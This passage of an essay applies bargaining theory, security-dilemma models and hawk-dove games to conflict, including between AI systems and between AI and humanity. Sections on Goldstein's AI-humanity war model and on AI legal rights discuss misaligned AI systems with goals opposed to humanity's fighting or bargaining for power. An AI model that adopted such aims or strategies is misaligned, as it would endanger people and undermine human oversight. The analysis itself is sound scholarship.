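Both sides could have been better off without a war. A expects 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 units if B attacks. If A gave B everything in the first period and made a binding promise to leave it 60 units in the second, B would get 160 in total and A would get 40. Both would prefer any binding promise of more than 50 and less than 70 units to war. But nobody can enforce such a promise, and B knows that A will have no reason to keep it once A is stronger.

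According to Fearon, the declining side fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" when its rival has grown stronger. That is B's reason for attacking, rather than an expectation that A will attack later. A and B know each other's motives perfectly, and neither needs to fear for its survival. Because the argument from power shifts works even without the uncertainty premise, it is one of the best arguments for expecting conflict under anarchy.

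Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its size and speed. Powell compares the surplus, which is what peace saves, with the rise in what the growing side could secure by fighting. In the example, A's expected gain from fighting rises by 40 units, from 30 to 70. This is more than the 20 units that peace saves, so bargaining fails. If A's later chance of victory were below 0.6 instead of 0.8, the rise would be less than 20 units and A could buy B off.

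In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing strength. A Russian promise not to exploit that strength in the Balkans would have been, in Fearon's words, "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

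### First strikes, strategic ground and indivisible prizes

A first-strike advantage can also prevent a deal. Suppose a surprise attack adds 15 percentage points to either side's chance of victory in the original one-period example. A could then expect 65 units from striking first and B 45. These total 110, so no split of the 100 units can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking. Powell treats this as another power shift, because an agent that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. The prospect of future dealings may not prevent an attack either, since a destroyed victim can't retaliate.

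Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every deal. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in this advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that summer. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems harder to solve.

Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. But in a model by Fearon that Powell extends, the weaker side gives way step by step, without fighting, as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Fighting can start when a small concession, such as land that includes a mountain pass, sharply increases the other side's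 strength.

Another possible obstacle to a deal is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

Powell argues that when a prize can't be divided, the obstacle to a deal is that the sides can't bind themselves to keep it. If A and B couldn't divide their site, they could hold a lottery that gave it to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. The lottery would be worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more for each than a fight at the same odds. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 30 units from fighting, so the lottery works only if something makes the loser accept the result.

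### When peace is expensive

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Suppose A and B must each spend 15 units in every period to deter the other, which leaves 70 units between them. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the site's output, but the winner could stop arming and use 80 units in every later period. If both care enough about the future, at least one of them expects to gain by fighting. President Eisenhower considered a similar problem in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

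This supports part of the case for armed waiting, because the waiting can use up the gains from peace. Models of mistrust address the separate question of how heavily cooperating agents need to arm. In this example, A and B would also both gain by halving their defences, if each could check the other's and neither became easier to attack.

Bargaining theory doesn't predict that these obstacles always lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 reply to Fearon by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. Fearon accepts a related point, that anarchy and secrets are constant features of international politics and so can't by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a deal. The theory therefore supports the view that conflict is a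 risk under anarchy, and it shows which changes would raise or lower that risk.

### Would AI systems reach a deal?

AI systems might be better than people at making deals, but greater intelligence alone doesn't remove the obstacles. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers AGIs that choose whatever they expect to serve their goals best. He argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, only three things can lead such agents into a fight they would all have preferred to avoid. Two are Fearon's: private information that an agent has reason to hide, and the inability to make binding promises.

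The remaining reason is miscoordination. Suppose A and B each make an irrevocable commitment before learning what the other has done. A commits to fight unless it gets 65 units, and B commits to fight unless it gets 45. Each demand falls within the bargaining range, but A and B fight because they were able to bind themselves to demands that total 110 units.

Clifton also considers agents that don't mind fighting. A spiteful agent values its rival's losses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. He thinks the extreme versions are unlikely, but milder ones would still shrink the bargaining range. Training might produce such agents by accident. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by hurting an opponent even if this also lowers its own score.

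In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) applies the theory to a possible war between AI systems and people. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would lose so little in a fight that the bargaining model no longer applies.

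Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. The outcome is hard to predict because benchmark scores don't translate into odds of victory, an AI system's plans are hard to read from its internal workings, and no such war has ever been fought. He recognises that both sides could find the odds hard to estimate and still agree on them, so he gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may weigh evidence very differently from people, many people may refuse to believe a machine could beat them, and bluffing may work better when neither side knows much.

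He also worries about power shifts, because AI systems improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may come to speed up their own improvement. Bargaining theory gives good reason for this worry, since sudden shifts are the hardest to bargain over. But a jump in test scores need not mean an equally large jump in the chance of winning a war, which also depends on hardware, energy and physical access.

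Goldstein sees no obvious room for compromise over self-improvement, since even a limited right to improve allows a limited shift in power. But the two-period example suggests that both sides might accept a limited shift, because A could grow until its chance of victory was almost 0.6 without giving B a reason to attack. Goldstein's own proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities fits this example better than does his claim that compromise is so hard.

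Goldstein's remaining concern is how a war might escalate. Human enemies often limit their wars at focal points, which are conspicuous boundaries such as a river or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory that could serve as hostages. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but in his model neither side gains by breaking a limit that it expects the other to keep. That makes it a coordination problem, which Fearon thinks a small number of states could usually solve by talking. The lack of focal points may therefore make a war worse without making it much more likely to start.

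Goldstein's suggested remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. According to *Conflict or Coexistence?*, a Debrief news report on his research, he does not argue that conflict is inevitable.

### Legal rights as a source of promises

If the problem is that nobody can enforce agreements, one remedy is to let courts enforce them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the view that AGIs will by default have goals that people don't want. They model the resulting conflict between people and AGIs as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means destroying or permanently disempowering the other side. A promise not to attack would not help much. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, explains that people would have little reason in a crisis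 to keep a promise that went against their interests, and that even a small change in the balance of power could break the peace.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits for harm. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they compare these rights to those that corporations and nation-states already have. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety. Economic rights would allow long series of small trades, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from these would far exceed those from war.

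Trade also helps where the threat of retaliation fails. Even if A could destroy B without risk, it would lose everything B would have produced later. In the two-period example, peace would be possible only if A and B gained at least 20 units in total from trade, because the surplus would then be at least as large as the power shift of 40. Salib and Goldstein do not make this calculation, but it shows how their remedy could work even while one side is growing stronger.

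Trade protects B only while B's future work is worth more to A than B's share of the site. If A learns to do the same work with fewer resources, A may prefer to take the energy. If people control the courts, an AI system has to trust that people won't repeal its rights, and a very powerful AI system could ignore a judgment it disliked. Legal rights can therefore support peace while both sides still need the institutions, but they can't create an enforcer stronger than both.

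### Agents that can read each other's code

Programs might be able to make credible promises without a court to enforce them. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. Suppose both submit the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing its program alone, so cooperation is stable even though they play only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

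The two programs must match exactly, so a single extra space could lead to defection. In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and co-authors replaced the comparison with a proof in their work on "robust cooperation". Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots will cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate itself, so P is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both FairBots cooperate. The programs need enough computing power to find the proof, but their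 code doesn't have to be identical.

In principle, such programs could solve the two-period problem. A could show B a program that hands over 60 units in the second period, and B would then have no reason to attack. Clifton describes a related idea, the "value handshake", in which two AGIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Like the merger of goals discussed earlier, a value handshake works only if neither side can later undo it.

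Readable code could also make bluffing harder. In the earlier example, A didn't know whether B would lose 10 units or 30 in a fight. A tough B, which would lose only 10, will prove it if it can, because A will then demand only 70 units. A will assume that a B which offers no proof is vulnerable and will demand 90, which a vulnerable B accepts. Neither kind of B has to fight. Economists call this "unravelling", because once the toughest agents reveal themselves, agents that stay silent reveal that they are weaker.

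Full disclosure can be dangerous, however, if the proof of B's strength would also reveal how to defeat it. Clifton suggests that agents could make copies of themselves that inspect one another and report back only what is needed to reach a deal. Alternatively, B could disclose its secret on condition that A commits to a fair settlement and to not using what it learns. Clifton cites his 2022 result with Anthony DiGiovanni that when agents can make both kinds of conditional commitment, there is always an efficient equilibrium, meaning one where no other deal would be better for everyone. Japan had no such method in 1904, when the evidence that might have persuaded Russia would also have helped Russia win.

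### Fake code, rival commitments and threats

These results assume that the program an agent shows is the one it runs. A could display a peaceful program while a different one controls its weapons. B would have to inspect A's hardware as well as its code, and keep inspecting both, since A could change the program later. Present AI systems are also hard to inspect because much of their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that people can copy but can't easily interpret. Clifton also warns that some agents may be so complex that nobody can learn how willing they are to fight except by running simulations that require a lot of computation.

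The order in which AI systems gain abilities may matter even more. Clifton points out that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. They might also delay making themselves more transparent if the work would let a rival get ahead. So proofs that ideal programs can cooperate give limited reassurance about the first systems capable of fighting.

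Even perfect transparency doesn't determine who gets what. If agents can make conditional commitments and hold lotteries, they can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In the original example, a program that insists on 69 units for A can be part of an equilibrium, and so can one that insists on 49 for B. If A and B choose these programs before seeing each other's, they will fight. Clifton suggests fallback rules, under which agents whose commitments clash would try another round of bargaining before carrying out punishment. They might disagree about these rules too, but each extra round gives them another chance to avoid a fight.

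The ability to make binding commitments also makes threats more credible. An agent that can prove it will carry out a threat may make threats more often, and some will fail because the target has committed to never giving in. Clifton therefore warns that modest improvements in this ability could increase losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would remove the problems of secrecy and broken promises.

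One proposed safeguard is a surrogate goal. Designers would build an AI system to respond to threats of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, just as it responds to threats against what its overseers value. If an enemy then threatened the harmless act and carried it out, nobody would lose anything important. This works only if the enemy believes the system will respond the same way to both kinds of threat and has no reason to prefer threatening what the overseers value.

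## Models of mistrust: must cooperating agents also arm?

Bargaining theory explains why agents with opposed interests may fail to reach a deal. Models of mistrust are used to study whether fear alone can make agents arm or fight when they would rather cooperate than exploit each other. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. If agents keep responding to one another's precautions, they may all spend more and be less secure than before.

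*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. In a town with police, people can bar their windows or move to a safer street without threatening anyone but criminals. States often cannot protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, British leaders saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon against them and often overlooked that their own fleet could seize German colonies and shipping in any quarrel.

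### A trust game with a hedge

Jervis compares the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who expects the others to chase rabbits should chase one too. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates.

Suppose two agents, A and B, can run their shared site together. A gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only B cooperates, 2 if both defect, and 0 if only A cooperates. With probability q, B is friendly and will cooperate. Otherwise it is hostile and will defect. On average A gets 4q by cooperating and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q by defecting, so it should cooperate only if q is above two thirds. If q is 60 percent, A defects even though it likes mutual cooperation best.

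A could also hedge by cooperating while giving up some of its payoff for protection, which would leave it with 3.6 if B is friendly and 1.8 if B is hostile.

| A's choice | B is friendly | B is hostile | Best for A if the chance that B is friendly is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate fully | 4 | 0 | above 82 percent |
| Cooperate with a hedge | 3.6 | 1.8 | between 25 and 82 percent |
| Defect | 3 | 2 | below 25 percent |

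The hedge is worth 1.8 + 1.8q on average. It replaces outright hostility when q is between 25 and 67 percent, and full trust when q is between 67 and 82 percent. In this game, hedging therefore makes cooperation possible over a much wider range of q than it spoils it. A gets 3.6 by continuing to work with a friendly B and only 3 by turning on it, so hedging gives A no incentive to attack a friendly B.

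The range in which A should hedge depends on how much A would lose from a betrayal. If A could recover quickly enough that betrayal left it with 1.6 instead of nothing, hedging would be best only between 25 and 33 percent. If betrayal left it with 1.8 or more, hedging would never be better than full trust. Jervis likewise thinks that fear of exploitation mainly drives the security dilemma, and that states escape the worst of it because they are harder to kill than people. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions because it was an island. Austria could not wait because it had strong neighbours on several sides, so it claimed a right to interfere in their internal affairs.

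### How a partner reads a hedge

The table treats q as fixed, but B may change its mind about A after seeing what A does. If the hedge is a weapon, B has to guess what it is for. Suppose B believes that hostile agents always buy weapons and that friendly agents buy them half the time. Each purchase then halves B's odds that A is friendly. B starts at 85 percent, which is high enough for it to trust A without a hedge. After one purchase its estimate falls to 74 percent, and B buys weapons as a hedge. If neither agent wants a fight, but A interprets B's purchases in the same way and both keep buying, five rounds bring each estimate down to 15 percent and both stop cooperating.

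This spiral depends on what B believes about friendly agents. If B knew that they arm as often as hostile ones, it could infer nothing about A's intentions from A's weapons. Jervis thinks leaders often fail to see this. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, and Senator Tom Connally agreed at a hearing that only a country planning aggression need fear the NATO treaty, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. A leader who reasons this way will take a frightened neighbour's protest as proof that the neighbour is planning aggression.

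Agents can also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a real threat. British leaders between the wars were so anxious to avoid a needless spiral that they treated Hitler's grievances as limited. Understanding the security dilemma helps an agent only if it can also recognise a partner that really is hostile.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

According to Jervis, two variables largely determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to take the other side's territory or to hold one's own. This affects how much each side must spend in an arms race. Suppose A spends 100 units on weapons. If each reply needs to be only half as large as the purchase it answers, B spends 50, A then spends 25, and their total spending never passes 200. If each reply has to be 20 percent larger, the race has no natural end. In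 a crisis, an advantage for attack also gives each side a reason to strike first.

Jervis's other variable is whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful agent can protect itself in ways an aggressor would not, and an aggressor's build-up gives others time to respond.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful agents have to behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but peaceful agents can often all be safe |
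| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; a build-up gives warning | Safest: peaceful agents have no reason to prepare for attack |

Jervis thinks most of history comes closest to the case where defence has the advantage but preparations for attack and defence look alike. Europe in 1914 resembled the most dangerous case because leaders expected a short war that favoured whoever moved first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender. Jervis argues that if armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. A false belief that weapons favour the attacker can therefore create the same danger even when defence has the advantage.

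Nuclear missiles have an effect similar to an advantage for defence, because neither side can attack without suffering retaliation, even though neither can protect its cities. In 1978, Jervis preferred missiles on submarines because they were useful for retaliation but not for destroying the other side's submarines, so each side could add more without weakening the other's ability to respond. On this reasoning, a system for finding the enemy's submarines is more threatening than another submarine.

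Many weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that the answer depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis replies that some cases are still clear. Fixed forts cannot be used to invade, while heavy mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through forts. So agents can sometimes arm without threatening each other much, but each needs to understand the other's weapons.

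### Can a few hostile agents make everyone arm?

A spiral can occur even if no one misreads the evidence. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two rational players who decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. The cost of building, c, differs from player to player, and each knows only its own. A player that stays unarmed while its partner arms loses d, and a player that arms while its partner does not gains a small amount μ. A player whose cost is below μ is hostile, meaning that it arms whatever the other does. All other players would prefer that nobody armed.

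If a player thinks its partner will arm with probability p, it should arm when its cost c is less than (1 − p)μ + pd. Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, with d = 12 and μ = 0.1, so that 1 percent of players are hostile. The chance of meeting one of them leads players with costs up to about 0.22 to arm, which brings the total to 2.2 percent. That raises the cost limit to 0.36 and the total to 3.6 percent. After 17 such steps, everyone arms.

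Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the share of players with costs up to c, multiplied by d, is at least c for every c, then everyone arming is the only equilibrium, however small μ is. They call this the multiplier condition. It can fail if few players have low costs. In the example, if nobody had a cost between 0.1 and 1, fear would stop spreading after the first step, and peace could hold among the other 99 percent. So in this model, fear can spread from a few hostile agents to everyone, but only under some distributions of costs.

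Even cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, can help. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which players call themselves "hawks" or "doves" before choosing whether to arm. Ordinary players say "dove" because they want peace, and the toughest players say it too, hoping to catch a partner unarmed. Fairly tough players, who mainly want to match their partner's choice, say "hawk". Two hawks then stay unarmed, while a hawk and a dove both arm. When two doves meet, only the toughest players arm. Because the fairly tough players have called themselves hawks, a gap in arming costs separates the toughest doves from the ordinary ones, and fear cannot spread across it. If hostile players are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

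Talk does not always help, though. There is also an equilibrium in which the players ignore each other's messages, and the result does not apply when striking first is so valuable that most players would attack a peaceful partner. Some players also lie about wanting peace. Hitler, for example, signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied signals that are harder to fake. In his 1997 model, which Baliga and Sjöström summarise, some states are greedy and others want only security, and a state's early choice of arms can reveal which kind it is. With only two kinds of state, fear doesn't spread step by step, so security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Kydd later studied costly reassurance, in which an agent can win trust by making a concession that a hostile agent would find too dangerous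 or expensive to copy. His main example is the Soviet concessions near the end of the Cold War.

In the trust game, suppose B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A is friendly, and A then scraps some of its weapons. If every friendly agent would do this but half of the hostile ones would copy it, B's estimate rises to 75 percent and B should keep its hedge. If only a quarter of hostile agents would copy it, the estimate rises to 86 percent and B can give up the hedge. Giving up part of a hedge can therefore reduce the need for hedging on both sides. The concession has to be large enough to deter hostile agents from copying it, but small enough that a friendly agent can survive if its partner takes advantage.

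### Weapons and the fear of surprise

Fear can also grow between peaceful sides that cannot be sure they see the situation the same way. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008), two groups decide in every period whether to stay peaceful or launch a surprise attack. Suppose lasting peace is worth 100 to each group, launching a surprise attack 80, a war that both start at once 40, and suffering a surprise attack 10. If both groups know these values, peace can last, because it is worth more to each of them than a surprise attack.

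Chassang and Padró i Miquel then give each group its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. A group can no longer be certain that its partner finds peace worthwhile, or that the partner thinks it does. Even when the errors become tiny, peace between equals can last only if it is worth more than

surprise attack + (war started by both − being surprised).

The part in brackets measures fear, because it is what a group gains by attacking a partner that is about to attack anyway. In the example, the sum is 80 + (40 − 10) = 110. Peace is worth only 100, so peace breaks down even though both groups prefer it to a successful surprise attack.

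More weapons may make peace easier or harder to keep. If they reduce the three war payoffs to 70, 35 and −10, the sum rises to 115. Attacking becomes less attractive, but being surprised becomes so much worse that peace is harder to keep. If weapons are so destructive that every kind of war is worth −100, it hardly matters who strikes first, and the sum falls to −100, which makes peace easier to keep. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this could be why nuclear weapons helped prevent direct fighting in the Cold War while semi-automatic rifles fuel civil wars.

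Unequal strength can also reduce fear. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by striking first, so unequal groups may stay at peace where equal ones would fight. But the weaker group still needs enough weapons to make conquest unprofitable. The model takes the stock of weapons as given and leaves out bargaining, so it shows which weapons make peace fragile but not which ones agents would choose to buy.

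### Can an armed peace last?

When agents do choose how much to arm, an armed peace can last. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993), two states repeatedly divide their resources between weapons and the things they actually value, and decide whether to attack. Powell finds conditions under which neither ever attacks. The states take turns, so each chooses its weapons knowing that the other can respond, and both arm enough to make attack unattractive. This hedging keeps the peace but uses resources that both would rather spend on something else.

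*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) changes the timing and reaches a less comforting result. Two countries choose weapons at the same time, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to attack. In one version of the paper's example, each country produces 100 units per period and values next period's output half as much as this period's. A country's chance of winning is proportional to its arms. The winner takes half of the loser's later output, and the loser keeps nothing.

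If war would cost each country 50 units or more, neither needs to arm, because even an easy conquest is worth no more than that. If war would cost 12.5 units or less, there is an equilibrium in which each spends 37.5 units on weapons and they fight at once, partly to avoid paying for weapons in every later period. Between these limits, war in any period is possible but not certain, and no single level of arms is stable. When both countries are heavily armed, either can save money by cutting back a little, and when both are weak, either can gain by arming and attacking.

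The countries therefore vary their arms unpredictably. Jackson and Morelli show that countries must sometimes choose to be "doves", which others sometimes attack, and sometimes "hawks", which attack doves. They must also sometimes choose to be "deterrents", with arms strong enough to hold off some attackers but too expensive to be worth choosing for conquest. If a hawk becomes more likely to beat a dove, wars can become rarer, because fewer countries risk being doves and more choose to be deterrents.

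This model strongly supports the idea of armed waiting, because the risk of war is the same in every period, so war eventually comes. But the result assumes that countries ignore the past when choosing their weapons, so they cannot reward restraint or punish cheating. It also assumes that they cannot make binding deals. When Jackson and Morelli add a chance of a binding settlement to a version with three levels of arms, war becomes less common overall. However, more countries arm heavily, because a hawk can now collect payments instead of fighting, and war becomes more likely in periods when no settlement is possible.

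Secrecy makes an armed peace harder to keep. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study states that start with no secrets but build up their forces before they bargain. The states have reasons to keep each other guessing about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If B were sure that A had bought enough weapons to keep the peace, A could secretly save the money by not buying them and rely on B's belief instead. B can work this out, so it can't be sure of A's strength.

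In *Known Unknowns*, Monteiro and Alex Debs reach a similar conclusion about sudden build-ups. When everyone can see a military investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. But if a state might arm in secret, its rival may attack without conclusive evidence that it has. A visible hedge is therefore often safer than a hidden one, for both its owner and the partner.

### Hedges that protect without threatening

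Cooperating agents have good reason to hedge against betrayal when it could hurt them badly and the expected loss from it is greater than what they would give up to protect themselves. But they don't always have to arm. A hedge threatens a partner to the extent that it makes attacking the partner more rewarding, and some hedges do this much less than others.

Weapons can clearly make peace less stable, but so can shields. In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008), Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that a missile defence protects its owner against a surprise attack and also against justified retaliation for its own. In the earlier example, a shield that added 25 units to the payoff from a surprise attack would raise it from 80 to 105, more than the payoff from peace. A shield can also reduce its owner's fear of a surprise attack, so its overall effect may be to make peace more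 or less stable. For patient agents it tends to make peace less stable, because the owner takes into account the protection it would have in every later period of a war it had started.

A promise to help only the victim of an attack avoids this problem. Suppose each side has an ally that, in a surprise attack, would add 20 units to the victim's payoff and take 20 from the attacker's. The attacker then gets 60 and the victim 30, so the sum that peace has to exceed falls from 110 to 60 + (40 − 30) = 70. Peace is worth 100, so it is now stable. But the ally has to be able to tell who attacked first. If it can't, its help works like a shield and may encourage aggression.

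Reserves are usually less alarming than weapons. If A stores enough energy to survive for a year without B, a betrayal does less damage, so A can trust B more readily. But a large enough reserve would also let A survive a war that it started. Jervis thinks an agent is in the best position when a single betrayal would hurt it little but a permanent end to cooperation would hurt it a great deal, because it can then risk trusting others and still has a reason to behave well.

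Being able to leave protects A without giving it anything that belongs to B. This protection works best when A has somewhere else to go and can take what it needs with it. Agents confined to one site with one source of energy can't rely on it much, so the claim that agents must fight is more plausible for them than for agents with room to move.

Inspection reduces the uncertainty. Jervis notes that it can calm present fears and give warning of future danger, though it can't guarantee that a partner will stay friendly. Splitting a large deal into many small ones works similarly, because each side can see how the other behaves while little is at stake. If A and B exchange energy in ten instalments and B betrays A, A loses one instalment and B loses all the later ones.

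Some agents have reason to refuse inspection. Baliga and Sjostrom, in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, consider a small country that faces a big one and may have weapons of mass destruction. By refusing inspectors, the small country can gain some protection without building the weapons, but the big country may attack it anyway. AI systems are also hard to monitor from outside. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* observes that satellites can show how much equipment a rival has and help estimate the capacity of its data centres, but cannot show which algorithms run there or what they can do.

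Hedging can fall to zero even under anarchy. In the trust game this happens once the chance that B is friendly passes 82 percent, or once betrayal would leave A no worse off than the hedge would. An agent can also do without weapons if its partner would need years to prepare an attack and could not hide the preparations, since the agent would have time to arm later. Sometimes conquest would bring no benefit. In *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013), Fearon supposes that the citizens of a democracy would give full rights to the people of any territory it took. Democracies then don't fight each other in his model, but wars involving an autocracy sometimes occur, when fighting takes fewer resources than deterrence.

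### Is mistrust built into anarchy?

Most of these models assume some risk that a partner is hostile. In 1992 the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that anarchy alone does not create this risk. Two agents that meet for the first time have no shared history and no settled idea of each other. They make gestures, interpret the responses, and gradually learn to treat each other as enemies or as friends. On this view, mistrust results from how agents have behaved, and they can unlearn it. Wendt later remarked that the United States feels less threatened by 500 British nuclear weapons than by five North Korean ones.

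Jervis, whose theory starts from anarchy, reports evidence that fits Wendt's argument. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other increased its arms. Arming can therefore reassure friends, even though it can start a spiral between suspicious neighbours.

Realists such as Mearsheimer reply that present friendship is weak evidence of future intentions. Jervis also points out that leaders change, values shift, and nobody can bind their successors to peace. If A disarms while B is friendly, A may not have time to rearm when B changes. On this view, even if Wendt is right about how mistrust arises, an agent that cares about survival has to prepare for the possibility that mistrust will return.

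This reply shows that some risk always remains, but not that it is always large enough to justify arming. In the trust game, an agent that faces a permanent 5 percent chance of betrayal still does best by trusting fully. The realist argument is strongest when a single betrayal would be fatal and could come without warning. It is much weaker when an agent could survive the first attack or see preparations long in advance. Some neighbouring states have stopped preparing for war with each other.

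Baliga and Sjöström's model also complicates Wendt's side of the dispute. Its players can all arm without any bad experience of each other, because a small chance of meeting a hostile player is enough to create mistrust. But under the same anarchy, and with hostile players just as rare, they can almost always avoid an arms race if they talk first and take each other's messages seriously. Anarchy therefore allows both outcomes, and what the players expect of each other helps determine which one occurs.

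## Evolutionary and ecological models: does selection reward fighting?

Fighting can become common in a population even if none of its members weighs risks or mistrusts its neighbours. It spreads if animals that fight leave more offspring than animals that retreat, and the offspring behave like their parents. Evolutionary models therefore test whether scarcity can lead to conflict through natural selection alone. In these models, payoffs stand for expected offspring, and a strategy succeeds if it becomes more common.

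### Hawks and doves

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price tried to explain why animals of the same species often settle disputes by display instead of trying to injure each other. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. The Hawk–Dove game is the best-known model to come out of their work.

In the hawk-dove model, two animals compete for a prize worth 40 points. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured hawk loses 100 points. A dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 40 points or losing 100, an average loss of 30. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time.

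| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −30 | 40 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 20 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 40(1 − h) − 30h = 40 − 70h, and a dove averages 20(1 − h). These averages are equal when h is 0.4. Hawks do better and spread when h is lower, and doves do when it is higher. The population therefore settles at 40 percent hawks, and 16 percent of meetings (0.4 × 0.4) are fights.

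Fighting never disappears from this population, because a lone hawk among doves would get 40 while they got 20, and it never takes over either. The share of hawks equals the prize divided by the loss from an injury, so if that loss were 400 instead of 100, only 10 percent would be hawks and 1 percent of meetings would be fights. But if the prize is larger than the loss, everyone fights. With a prize of 120 and a loss of 100, two hawks average 10 each, a dove that meets a hawk gets nothing, and hawks do better than doves against either type of opponent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would average 60 if all were doves.

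Maynard Smith and Price also considered animals that adjust to their opponent. Their main conclusion was that an animal should start with a display and fight in earnest only if its opponent does. In a population of these retaliators, each retaliator gets a payoff of 20 and an invading hawk gets −30. All the retaliators are armed and ready to fight, but none starts a fight. While there are no hawks, doves do just as well as retaliators, so doves can become more common by chance. Once doves make up more than about 71 percent of the population, hawks can spread again.

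### Owners and animals with nothing to lose

Animals can avoid fighting altogether by following a rule such as "fight as the owner, retreat as the intruder". With the original payoffs, if every animal follows this rule and is the owner in half its meetings, each averages 20. A hawk in this population would average only 5, because it would win without a fight as owner but get −30 as intruder. A dove would average 10. The rule is stable even if owners are no stronger than intruders.

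Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, showed why this peace can fail. An animal that fights risks the offspring it could still have had by retreating. Suppose breeding requires a territory, territories last a long time and vacancies are rare. An intruder that respects owners then has almost no prospect of breeding, so it has little to lose by fighting. If its future is worth only 10 and it has an even chance of winning a territory worth 40, fighting gains it (40 − 10)/2 = 15 on average, while retreating gains it nothing. Grafen calls this the "desperado effect". Respect for ownership also makes a territory more valuable, because whoever wins it can expect to keep it.

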